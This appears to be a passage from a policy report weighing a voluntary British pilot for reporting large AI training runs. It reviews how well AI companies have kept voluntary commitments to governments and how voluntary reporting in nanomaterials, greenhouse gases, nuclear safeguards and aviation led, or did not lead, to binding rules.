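The companies that join will probably be the ones that worry officials least. Suppose, in the participation model, that reporting would cost a careful developer £500,000 because it already keeps good records, and a careless one £3 million, including the damage from revealing poor results. If a law is 40 per cent likely and would cost either of them £5 million, refusing has an expected cost of £2 million, so only the careful company joins. The government would need to make a law more than 60 per cent likely to attract both.

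Supporters can reply that the pilot is for working out how to report runs, and that careful companies are enough for that. Officials would also learn from these companies' reports what a normal run looks like. And a careful company can still train a dangerous model, so its reports are useful in themselves. But a pilot with only careful members would give officials a poor idea of how many companies would file late or leave things out if the law required reporting.

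This becomes dangerous if officials or the public forget who is missing. Ministers might tell Parliament that they are monitoring large training runs when they are monitoring only three companies' runs. They can guard against this by stating each time what they haven't checked and which companies they haven't heard from. In its comments on a proposed American reporting rule, the Future of Life Institute suggested adding a confidential channel for employees of AI companies and a registry of large concentrations of advanced chips, which would give officials information from other sources. An employee channel would work in a voluntary pilot, at least for the companies taking part. A complete registry would probably need a law, because the companies that most need to be on it are the least likely to volunteer.

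### Could it put off a law?

Fleckinger and Glachant show how voluntary action can weaken the threat that produced it. In their model the regulator decides how hard to push for a law, and pushing harder takes more effort. Suppose that compulsory reporting is worth 10 to the public and no reporting is worth nothing, and that raising the probability of a law to p costs the regulator 10p². The regulator keeps pushing until the extra effort is no longer worth the extra chance of success:

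20p = 10, so p = 50 per cent

Now suppose that companies already report voluntarily, in a way that is worth 4. A law would add only 6, so:

20p = 10 − 4, so p = 30 per cent

The numbers are invented, but in the model the probability always falls when companies do more on their own. Fleckinger and Glachant were describing steps that a firm takes before it negotiates, and a pilot that already supplied reports would reduce the benefit of a law in the same way. They also find that these early steps leave the public better off if the regulator can only legislate, but worse off if it then negotiates a voluntary agreement, because the firm has acted partly to get easier terms. An earlier model, with a different order of moves and a subsidy for the firm, gives the opposite result for agreements, so the question is far from settled. Still, a government would be wise to decide what it wants in a training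 run report before companies start publishing figures of their own choice.

A pilot could also make a law more likely by making it easier to write. If officials have already tested the definitions, the effort of passing a law might fall from 10p² to 6p². The regulator would then push until 12p = 6, which brings the probability back to 50 per cent. Whether a pilot delays a law therefore depends on whether officials learn enough from it to make up for the pressure it relieves. The obvious precaution is to set two dates at the start, one for the pilot to end and one by which ministers must say whether they will legislate. Ministers could still ignore these deadlines, but the public would be able to see that they had.

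### Large companies and everyone else

A company that joins to reduce the cost of complying with the eventual law will try to influence that law. The idea's history gives reason for suspicion. Anthropic employees helped write the *Future of compute review* submission, and an OpenAI researcher helped write the 2023 proposal. The industry's own Frontier Model Forum describes its rules for counting compute as "based on expert consensus".

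The proposals may still be sound. The Forum's rule for merging models is stricter than the one Erben and colleagues proposed in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. But the Forum's brief doesn't mention synthetic data, and leaving that out of the count can keep a large run below the threshold. A small gap in a definition can help a company more than extensive open lobbying. The pilot should therefore publish its definitions in draft and invite comments from academics and small developers, who have no large runs to protect.

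In the United States, smaller developers have already complained about a voluntary scheme. Only a handful of companies were present when the White House presented its framework for reviewing new models in August 2026, according to a source quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks, but the source said officials had not clearly defined either term. It also appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download.

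Open-weight developers might welcome the exclusion because it spares them some work, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government seems to have approved them. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that, as Nolan notes, worry Washington most. A reporting pilot would avoid some of these problems because a FLOP threshold applies equally to open and closed models. To avoid the rest, it would have to publish its terms and let any developer apply. It should also forbid members from advertising their participation as a sign that their models are safe.

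### Those who want no reporting at all

Some people object even to voluntary compute reporting with a short form. They argue that training a model harms nobody, that the government should not collect companies' plans, and that voluntary schemes rarely stay voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a version of the last argument about the White House framework. Nolan quotes him calling the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach. Thierer was talking about reviews of finished models, but the same reasoning could apply to training runs.

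A voluntary pilot largely removes the objection to compulsion, provided that the government doesn't punish companies for declining, but critics can still object that it may lead to licensing. Whittlestone and colleagues mention compulsory reporting and a possible future licence in the same sentence, so critics who expect one to follow the other have not misread them. Someone who thinks that licensing would be a disaster has a good reason to oppose even a small pilot. If the worry is only that the reports will be useless, a cheap trial with an end date is the best way to find out. The trial would also replace the invented £1 million with a real cost. That cost matters because, as Dranove and Jin note, if companies stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them to disclose can cost society more than it gains.

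### Which companies are "committed"?

The 2023 proposal did not explain how to recognise a company "particularly committed to responsible development". If officials chose the companies they trusted, they would probably choose those they already knew, and other developers would reasonably complain of favouritism.

A public promise is a more objective test. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments, on which Belfield based his list, promised to develop a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". He asks each company to explain how it will monitor a run closely enough to make that assessment. If a company can't explain this, its commitment isn't useful. But some of the sixteen signatories don't train the largest models, and a developer founded since the commitments were made has had no chance to sign. Signing also doesn't show that a company has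 kept its word.

Compute is a better basis for deciding whom to invite. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute thresholds should be used to pick out models for notification and closer scrutiny, and officials can use them to pick out developers in the same way. They could write to every company that has announced plans to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP or, by public estimates, has already trained one. This would miss some capable developers. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI would get a letter for Grok 4, but Moonshot AI would not get one for Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. Any other developer should therefore be able to apply, and officials could also invite those whose models do unusually well on public tests.

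The government would send every company the same published terms. A company that signs would agree to file reports before, during and after each run, file a statement in quarters with no run, give officials access to the records they need, and not punish employees who talk to the pilot team. The pilot would count any company that signs as committed and remove it from the public list if it misses two filings in a row, so officials would never have to judge its character. A company with a poor safety record should be welcome to join on these terms, since its reports might be more informative than anyone else's.

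## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises to governments?

A company could sign the pilot's terms and then file no reports. Nobody knows how likely this is, because Britain has never announced a pilot of this kind. But the largest developers have made several voluntary promises to governments since 2023, mostly about testing, security and openness. None of the promises discussed here required a company to report a training run, but companies' record on them gives some idea of how they act when no law compels them.

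### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September. Apple joined in July 2024 (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study harms to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies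 kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the original text. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the promise to "protect children", which doesn't specify how much a company must do.

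The average company met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53 per cent. OpenAI met 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, while Apple met only four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent. The members' higher average is mildly encouraging for a reporting pilot, which would mostly invite companies like them. But some of the low scorers hardly develop models, so several of the promises made little sense for them.

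The results for individual indicators are more useful than the averages:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Publish what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Publish which uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Join a forum that passes on information about risks | 7 |
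| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of the British body. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government anything that wasn't already public.

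Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored nothing. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual companies' scores. Three companies each met two of the three indicators for weight security, and two others must have met one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent.

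Low scores don't prove that companies broke their promises. The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves, and most of the promises didn't require a company to publish anything. A company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights, and one that told officials about every training run in confidence would have earned no points for doing so. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done so anyway.

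The low score for sharing information with government matters most for a compute pilot. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, by signing agreements that let the US institute test their models. Meta claimed to have kept the promise by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for information beyond what the public already had. The White House had not specified which information companies should share or when, so Meta could choose an easy interpretation. That would have been harder if the White House had asked companies to fill in a form with the expected FLOP a month before training.

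The commitments also left unclear which models they covered. In July 2023 they applied to models "overall more powerful" than any then available. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. A company could argue about whether a new model was more powerful overall, especially if it was better at coding but worse at writing. A compute threshold leaves less to argue about, provided the pilot defines how to count compute.

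### The G7's code of conduct and the OECD's form

The governments of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in December 2023. In March 2024 they committed to monitoring whether organisations applied it, with help from the OECD, an international body made up mostly of rich countries. The OECD tested a reporting form on volunteers in the summer of 2024 and launched the final version in February 2025. Companies had signed the White House commitments but not the G7 code, so those that did not submit the form were not breaking a promise.

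The form has 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems and labels AI-generated content. None of the sections is about compute or training runs, though a company could mention a run under transparency. The form is mainly about how the organisation manages AI, not what it is building. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 of the first 24 reports described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. A developer could therefore answer every question without revealing that it was training a new model.

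The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues studied, nine came from Japan, seven from the United States and none from Britain. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Three came from organisations with fewer than ten employees, and several organisations marked multiple questions as not applicable. Turnout was respectable for a voluntary scheme, but readers struggle to compare the reports. Bogen and colleagues recommend deciding who the reports are for and doing more to verify their contents.

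Version 2.0 of the form draws on feedback and the results of a pilot phase, and it is open to companies that only use or supply AI systems as well as those that develop them. The OECD will include reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next review. Widening the scheme will probably bring in more reports and make them even harder to compare. A compute pilot should instead collect the same short list of facts from a few companies.

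The OECD's experience supports one argument for starting with a pilot, because officials went from a trial to a working form in well under a year and revised it again after the first round. But the form is still voluntary, and organisations that tried it in 2024 had no obligation to keep reporting.

### The American testing agreements

The agreements that earned OpenAI and Anthropic their points led to regular model assessments. The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites department figures showing that it had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's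 priorities. Tom's Hardware describes these five companies as every major American frontier developer, although they do not include Meta.

A government agency can count the models it has tested, so its total is better evidence than anything in the scoring of the White House commitments. The total doesn't show how many models the companies held back, or how long the testers had with each one. Still, several companies repeatedly gave officials something valuable and confidential, though no law required it.

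The arrangement depends heavily on politics, though. CAISI has no permanent legal standing. The administration removed one of its directors, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon when it renegotiated its testing agreement. A small team that receives compute reports would be at least as vulnerable, since few people outside government would notice if it closed.

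In the summer of 2026 the White House added the unpublished framework under which developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The June order behind it came 17 months after President Trump revoked President Biden's order. It restored a voluntary review of models but not President Biden's requirement to report large training runs, so PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) is not quite right to describe it as a full circle.

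According to Nolan, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints. This is reasonable, because test results from a half-trained model may not hold for the finished one, but it delays the review until training is over. Officials would have received the model in the mock report on 1 June at the earliest, five weeks too late to question the extra training on code.

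The reviewers reportedly keep submitted models in high-security environments, log all access and limit use by the company's employees. Nolan points out that many earlier proposals had overlooked such internal use. However, the limit seems to apply only during the review, not to earlier internal use.

The framework is secret, so outsiders can't check whether companies have kept to it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September, organisations on the left and right sent the administration a letter asking it to release the framework. They warned that the secrecy would probably reduce public trust.

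### Britain loses access and gets it back

Britain's AI Security Institute relied on similar voluntary agreements, which followed a 2023 promise of early access from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute first. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release days earlier.

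Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than Anthropic's ordinary products, and only vetted American organisations could use it. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* explains that Anthropic also sold Claude Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with stricter protections, more widely. A report on the shared model's training run would have covered both versions, but would not have replaced a test of Mythos 5.1.

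Anthropic gave no public reason for the refusal. It declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to a summary in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, and had said only that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The British institute didn't get an explanation either, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. The institute later published a letter stating that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model, but this doesn't explain why access was restricted.

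Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. Nobody confirmed this, but it soon looked more plausible. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Britain's early access to Astra would be consistent with that policy if American officials had finished testing the model first.

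The American government dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

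British officials could not insist on the access they had come to expect, whether or not Washington was behind the refusal over Mythos 5.1. They regained access for later models through weeks of diplomacy, including conversations at a summit with King Charles. The companies' original promise doesn't seem to have helped much.

A British reporting pilot would face the same difficulty. Most of the companies it would invite are American, and American officials could consider a report on a planned run even more sensitive than a model that is about to go on sale. Britain should therefore ask for Washington's agreement before the pilot starts. The terms could also require a company to say, if it legally can, when it is withholding a report at another government's request. British officials would then know whether to complain to the company or to its government.

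### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Under the two-page document, companies monitor their own models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and a board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

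Under the accord, companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the resulting reports go to the board committee, not to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

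At first the accord had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some after a meeting with the companies, as reported by CNA (2026):

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models accessing systems in unexpected ways |
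| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

None of this requires a company to tell the government that it is training a model, how much compute the run will use or when it will end. An auditor could confirm that every declared model has working controls without asking for a complete list of training runs.

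The deadlines are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask a company in January whether it has hired an auditor and which one. But meeting them doesn't show much about the quality of the audits. Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor and agree on access, so some companies may name one that has barely started work. It will take longer to find out whether auditors report unwelcome findings and whether boards act on them.

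A reporting pilot could use the accord. A board committee that oversees controls during training needs to know which large models the company is training. If the company lists these models for its directors, it could send officials a copy with the dates and FLOP figures added. This would take little extra work, but the company's lawyers might word the list more cautiously if they knew the government would read it.

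### Where a compute report fits

Companies most reliably kept promises to publish what their models can do and to join a forum. Publishing a model's abilities also advertises it, and joining a forum requires little of a company. The largest developers also gave the government access to models fairly often, but with interruptions and mostly near release. There is much less evidence that they shared confidential information with governments about work at an earlier stage.

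A training run report is like the promises that were easy to keep in that the company already has the figures. Otherwise it is closer to the promises that companies kept less reliably. It is confidential, so it doesn't impress customers, and it is most useful before training, when the company has the most to lose from a leak. Companies in a pilot would probably file the final figures fairly reliably, since some already announce such facts at launch. They would be most likely to skip the month's notice before training. Anthropic disclosed how it divided its compute although no law required it to, which suggests that a desire for secrecy isn't always what stops companies from reporting, but it published that figure two months after the week it described.

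Two of the 16 companies shared information with government, but that rate slightly understates how many would do so in a pilot, because a pilot wouldn't invite most of the 16. Among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, two shared information. If the testing agreements of May 2026 also count as sharing, Google and Microsoft raise that to four. On that measure, it took almost three years for four of the six most cooperative companies to keep a promise they had made in July 2023.

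The improvement probably came about because each testing agreement gave a company a specific task to do for a specific agency. In the 2023 commitments, companies had agreed to share information with governments in general. The pilot's terms should therefore name the office that receives the reports, list the fields in each report and set a date for each filing. The government should also publish which companies have filed each quarter. Otherwise, researchers scoring the pilot from public evidence would have to give the same mark to a company that reported every run and one that reported none.

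## Where has voluntary reporting led to binding rules in other fields?

The promises AI companies have made to governments are too recent to show whether voluntary arrangements tend to become law, but other fields have a longer history. Britain and the United States both asked companies to report on nanomaterials. American companies could report greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily for about 15 years before large emitters were required to. Several states let nuclear inspectors try out new methods on their territory before a new agreement existed. American pilots have reported their own mistakes in confidence since 1976, without any law requiring it.

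### Engineered nanomaterials

Engineered nanomaterials have particles or structures smaller than about 100 nanometres. Familiar substances can behave differently at that size, which may make them more useful, more harmful or both. The British environment department, Defra (2006), said in its response to comments on its planned voluntary reporting scheme that there was very little evidence about the risks. It therefore found it hard to tell how far existing controls covered these materials or what new ones might be needed. A pilot scheme for reporting AI training runs would start with much the same uncertainty about risks and controls.

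The British scheme opened in September 2006 and was to run for two years. It asked companies and academic researchers for data on the physical and toxic properties of their materials, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. The minister, Lord Rooker, called it "critical" that as many organisations as possible took part, and the chairman of the industry's trade association welcomed the scheme. In a response published by the Royal Society, Britain's scientific academies also supported it, provided that it didn't delay research into health and environmental effects.

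Few organisations reported to Defra's voluntary scheme. Bergeson (2007) reports in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* that Defra had six submissions by April 2007, four from industry and two from universities. Officials had spoken to companies and expected more, but there were only nine by December, and the next quarterly update had no new ones. Technology Law Source (2008) reports that Defra then recommended stating the scheme's aims and data requirements more clearly. Twenty months after the launch, officials were still trying to find out who might have something to report, and Defra helped to pay for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*).

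The last count from that year was 11 submissions. Britain never set up a compulsory register. Binding duties came from the European Union, which required companies to notify it of nanomaterials in cosmetics from 2013 and to supply specific data on nanoscale forms of chemicals from 2020. The 11 British submissions probably had little influence on either requirement.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared its voluntary pilot more thoroughly. It held the first public meeting in June 2005, consulted scientists twice, and opened the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), officials approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

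The programme filled a gap in the law. Companies already had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, and since 2005 the agency had received more than 50 such notices for nanoscale materials. It could respond by requiring respirators, limiting uses or ordering tests. But EPA treated a nanoscale form of an existing chemical as the same chemical, so a company could start making it without giving notice. The programme asked companies to volunteer, within six months, what they knew about all their nanoscale materials, including properties, hazards, uses and precautions. A second part asked them to sponsor new tests.

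By the deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 materials. By December 2008, 29 had reported on 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to report. Even if EPA had contacted all 29, fewer than one in five of the organisations it contacted had responded. Only four companies agreed to help with new tests.

EPA also estimated how much companies had left unreported, which few voluntary schemes try to do. It took a database of nanomaterial suppliers and a list of consumer products, removed the materials outside its remit, and identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Submissions covered 28 of them, and for 13 of those, companies had reported only research materials. Many chemicals come in several nanoscale forms, and about 90 per cent of the forms likely to be on sale went unreported. The estimate is rough because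 the supplier database included foreign companies and the product list relied on manufacturers' claims, but these errors are unlikely to account for most of such a large gap.

EPA called its voluntary reporting programme successful, but the Environmental Defense Fund called it a failure in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009). There was a case for both views. Officials learned which materials were still in the laboratory, how companies protected their workers and how to word questions about substances that were hard to define. But they learned little about toxicity or what happens to the materials in the environment, which was what they most needed to know. Companies were fairly willing to share information they already had, but very few would produce more. A pilot for reporting AI training runs has an advantage here, because developers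 already plan their compute and test their largest models.

The programme also helped EPA identify several companies that should have filed compulsory notices for carbon nanotubes or similar materials. That was useful for enforcement, but it might have discouraged companies unsure of their own compliance from reporting.

In January 2009, EPA said it would consider using its legal powers to fill the gaps. It proposed a compulsory reporting rule in 2015 and adopted it in January 2017, eight years after publishing the 90 per cent estimate. Companies that made or processed nanoscale forms of existing chemicals had to report once on quantities, uses, exposure and any health data they already had, but they didn't have to run new tests. The voluntary programme had given EPA a good argument for the rule and some practice in writing the questions, but the agency still acted slowly.

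### Greenhouse gases

The American greenhouse-gas registry attracted far more participants but had a different problem, because they could choose what to report. Congress ordered the registry in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the Department of Energy issued the first rules in 1994. Any organisation could report its emissions, the cuts it had made, or carbon it had stored in forests or elsewhere. According to the Department's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006), the original rules were deliberately flexible to encourage as many participants as possible. A company could choose which gases to include and whether to report its total emissions or just one project.

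For 1998, 187 organisations reported 1,507 projects, according to Petroleum News. They claimed to have cut or offset 212 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 3.2 per cent of the country's emissions. Nearly all the largest electricity generators took part. By 2006 the registry had received reports from 425 organisations, including a few households.

The prospect of a law limiting emissions made voluntary reporting more attractive. The 1992 act said participants could use their records to demonstrate the reductions they had achieved, which would be valuable if a later law gave credit for early cuts. Companies therefore had much more reason to record reductions than increases.

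Electricity companies also had to report their fuel use to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, so researchers could calculate their actual emissions and compare them with the registry. Kim and Lyon (*Strategic environmental disclosure*, 2011) found that participants as a group had increased their emissions while reporting reductions, and that companies that stayed out had reduced theirs. An earlier University of Michigan summary of the research, *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), says that emissions had actually risen in 323 (59 per cent) of the 550 reports examined.

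Lyon said the companies weren't lying. Suppose a company modernised one power station, cutting emissions by 2 million tonnes a year, but burned more coal at its others, adding 5 million. Under the original rules, it could report only the modernisation and claim a reduction of 2 million tonnes, although its total emissions had risen by 3 million. It could also measure the saving against a hypothetical baseline, its own estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted.

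The study doesn't show that joining the registry made emissions rise. Participants tended to be large companies and, according to the 2007 summary, faced growing demand. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity. It is less clear why companies joined. The 2007 summary says participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups, whereas the 2011 article says pressure from such groups made companies less likely to join. The finding of selective reporting is firmer because it rests on a comparison with compulsory fuel data.

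A compute pilot would invite the same behaviour if companies could choose which runs to report or how to count them. A developer could truthfully report one efficient run and leave out three larger ones. Officials would have trouble noticing the omission because there is no compulsory record of chip use comparable to the fuel data.

President Bush ordered improvements to the registry in 2002, and tighter guidelines took effect in 2006. A large company now had to report emissions for the whole company if it wanted to "register" its reductions, a new and more prestigious status. Others could still file a simpler report. Only 30 organisations took part in the first round under the new guidelines, according to EIA's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases 2009* (2011), the annual summary from the department's statistical agency. Their direct emissions came to about 3 per cent of the national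 total.

Stricter rules may have driven the others away, but the new online form also wasn't ready until November 2009, three years after the previous round, and by then a compulsory scheme was about to begin. A company that would soon have to report to EPA had little reason to learn a second system.

The Department of Energy had no legal power to make its own registry compulsory, as it told people who asked it to do so. Congress instead turned to EPA in a spending act for 2008. EPA's *Proposed Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2009) set a general threshold of 25,000 tonnes a year for industrial sites and was intended to provide "accurate and comprehensive" data for future policy. The National Law Review notes that EPA based the final rule on its existing powers under the Clean Air Act, not on the spending act.

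EPA's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009) took effect on 29 December of that year. Like the 2023 compute proposal, it required reporting above a threshold but didn't limit the activity being reported. EPA expected the rule to cover about 85 per cent of American emissions. The registry did little to bring about the rule, because although it had shown that companies could measure their emissions, it hadn't produced figures that anyone could add up or compare.

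Tomar (2023) finds that industrial sites cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent after compulsory reporting began, apparently because they could compare themselves with similar sites. This result isn't directly comparable with Kim and Lyon's findings on the registry, because Tomar studied total emissions from individual sites, while Kim and Lyon studied the carbon intensity of whole companies. It still suggests that figures become more useful when everyone has to report them in the same way.

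The compulsory scheme may not last, because in September 2025 EPA proposed to abolish it for most of the more than 8,000 sites it covers. The National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports that EPA had not made a final decision by October 2026, when it moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions to March 2027. Some companies had asked EPA to keep all or part of the scheme.

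### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspection is the best example of trials that led to binding rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For two decades, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting, and had left most of this work out of its declarations.

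In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, named for the year it started and the two years it had to produce proposals. A small minority of the agency's more than 120 members, including Australia, Canada, Finland and Sweden, volunteered to host field trials. They gave inspectors information about more of their nuclear activities, such as research that involved no nuclear material, and let them visit more places at shorter notice. Inspectors also tested environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces with a cloth and send the dust to a laboratory. A few particles of uranium can show that it has been enriched further than the state has admitted.

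The trials showed which measures worked and how much effort they took. They also helped the agency separate the measures it could already use from those that needed new legal authority. It adopted the first group in 1995. The rest went into the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. About 140 states have since brought a version of the protocol into force, which makes it binding on them.

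After Iraq, most governments already accepted that they needed stronger rules, so the volunteers only had to test whether particular rules would work. Governments expected proposals by a set date. The trials couldn't bring in unwilling states, because each state decides whether to accept the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and in 2021 stopped applying it for the second time.

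Trial inspections also preceded the Chemical Weapons Convention, and this time private companies took part. From the late 1980s, Western and Soviet-bloc governments ran trials at chemical plants and sent the results to the negotiators in Geneva. Britain also held practice inspections at military sites. These helped to develop "managed access", which lets the host cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms inspectors enter, as long as it finds another way to answer their questions. The convention, which opened for signature in 1993, includes managed access. Companies that feared for their trade secrets could see in advance what an inspection would involve. A pilot could do the same for AI developers worried about showing their job logs to an official.

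### Aviation

In December 1974 an airliner's crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington's Dulles airport. The plane descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same high ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

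The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all use the system. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes phone the sender, and then remove anything that could identify them. The system has received more than 2 million reports, and NASA issues alerts about the hazards they describe.

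If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot with a recent violation can't claim it. It gives pilots more reason to report because the FAA has binding rules and punishes people who break them.

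This reporting has stayed voluntary for 50 years because binding rules already require operators to report accidents and certain serious incidents immediately. The voluntary system collects smaller mistakes, which investigators would otherwise rarely hear about and which people might hide if they were legally required to report them. European law now requires countries to run both kinds of system. Nobody can tell from the voluntary reports how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many people don't report, and NASA warns readers not to use them that way.

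The closest equivalent in AI is adverse-event reporting, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend for harms that appear once people are using a model. An engineer's account of a near miss during training would also be comparable. A training run report is more like a flight plan, because it describes what a company intends to do and no other report can replace it if it is missing.

### Comparing the schemes

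The schemes differ most in why anyone would take part and in what officials could check:

| Scheme | Participation | Threat of law | Protection for participants | Independent checks | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nanomaterials | 11 submissions | Vague | Confidentiality | None to speak of | From the EU, years later |
| American nanomaterials | 29 organisations by December 2008 | EPA had powers but set no date | Confidentiality for trade secrets | Comparison with product lists | Yes, after nine years |
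| American greenhouse gases | 187 organisations for 1998 | Possible limits, with hope of credit for early cuts | Choice of what to report | Fuel data, for electricity companies | Yes, after 15 years, from another agency |
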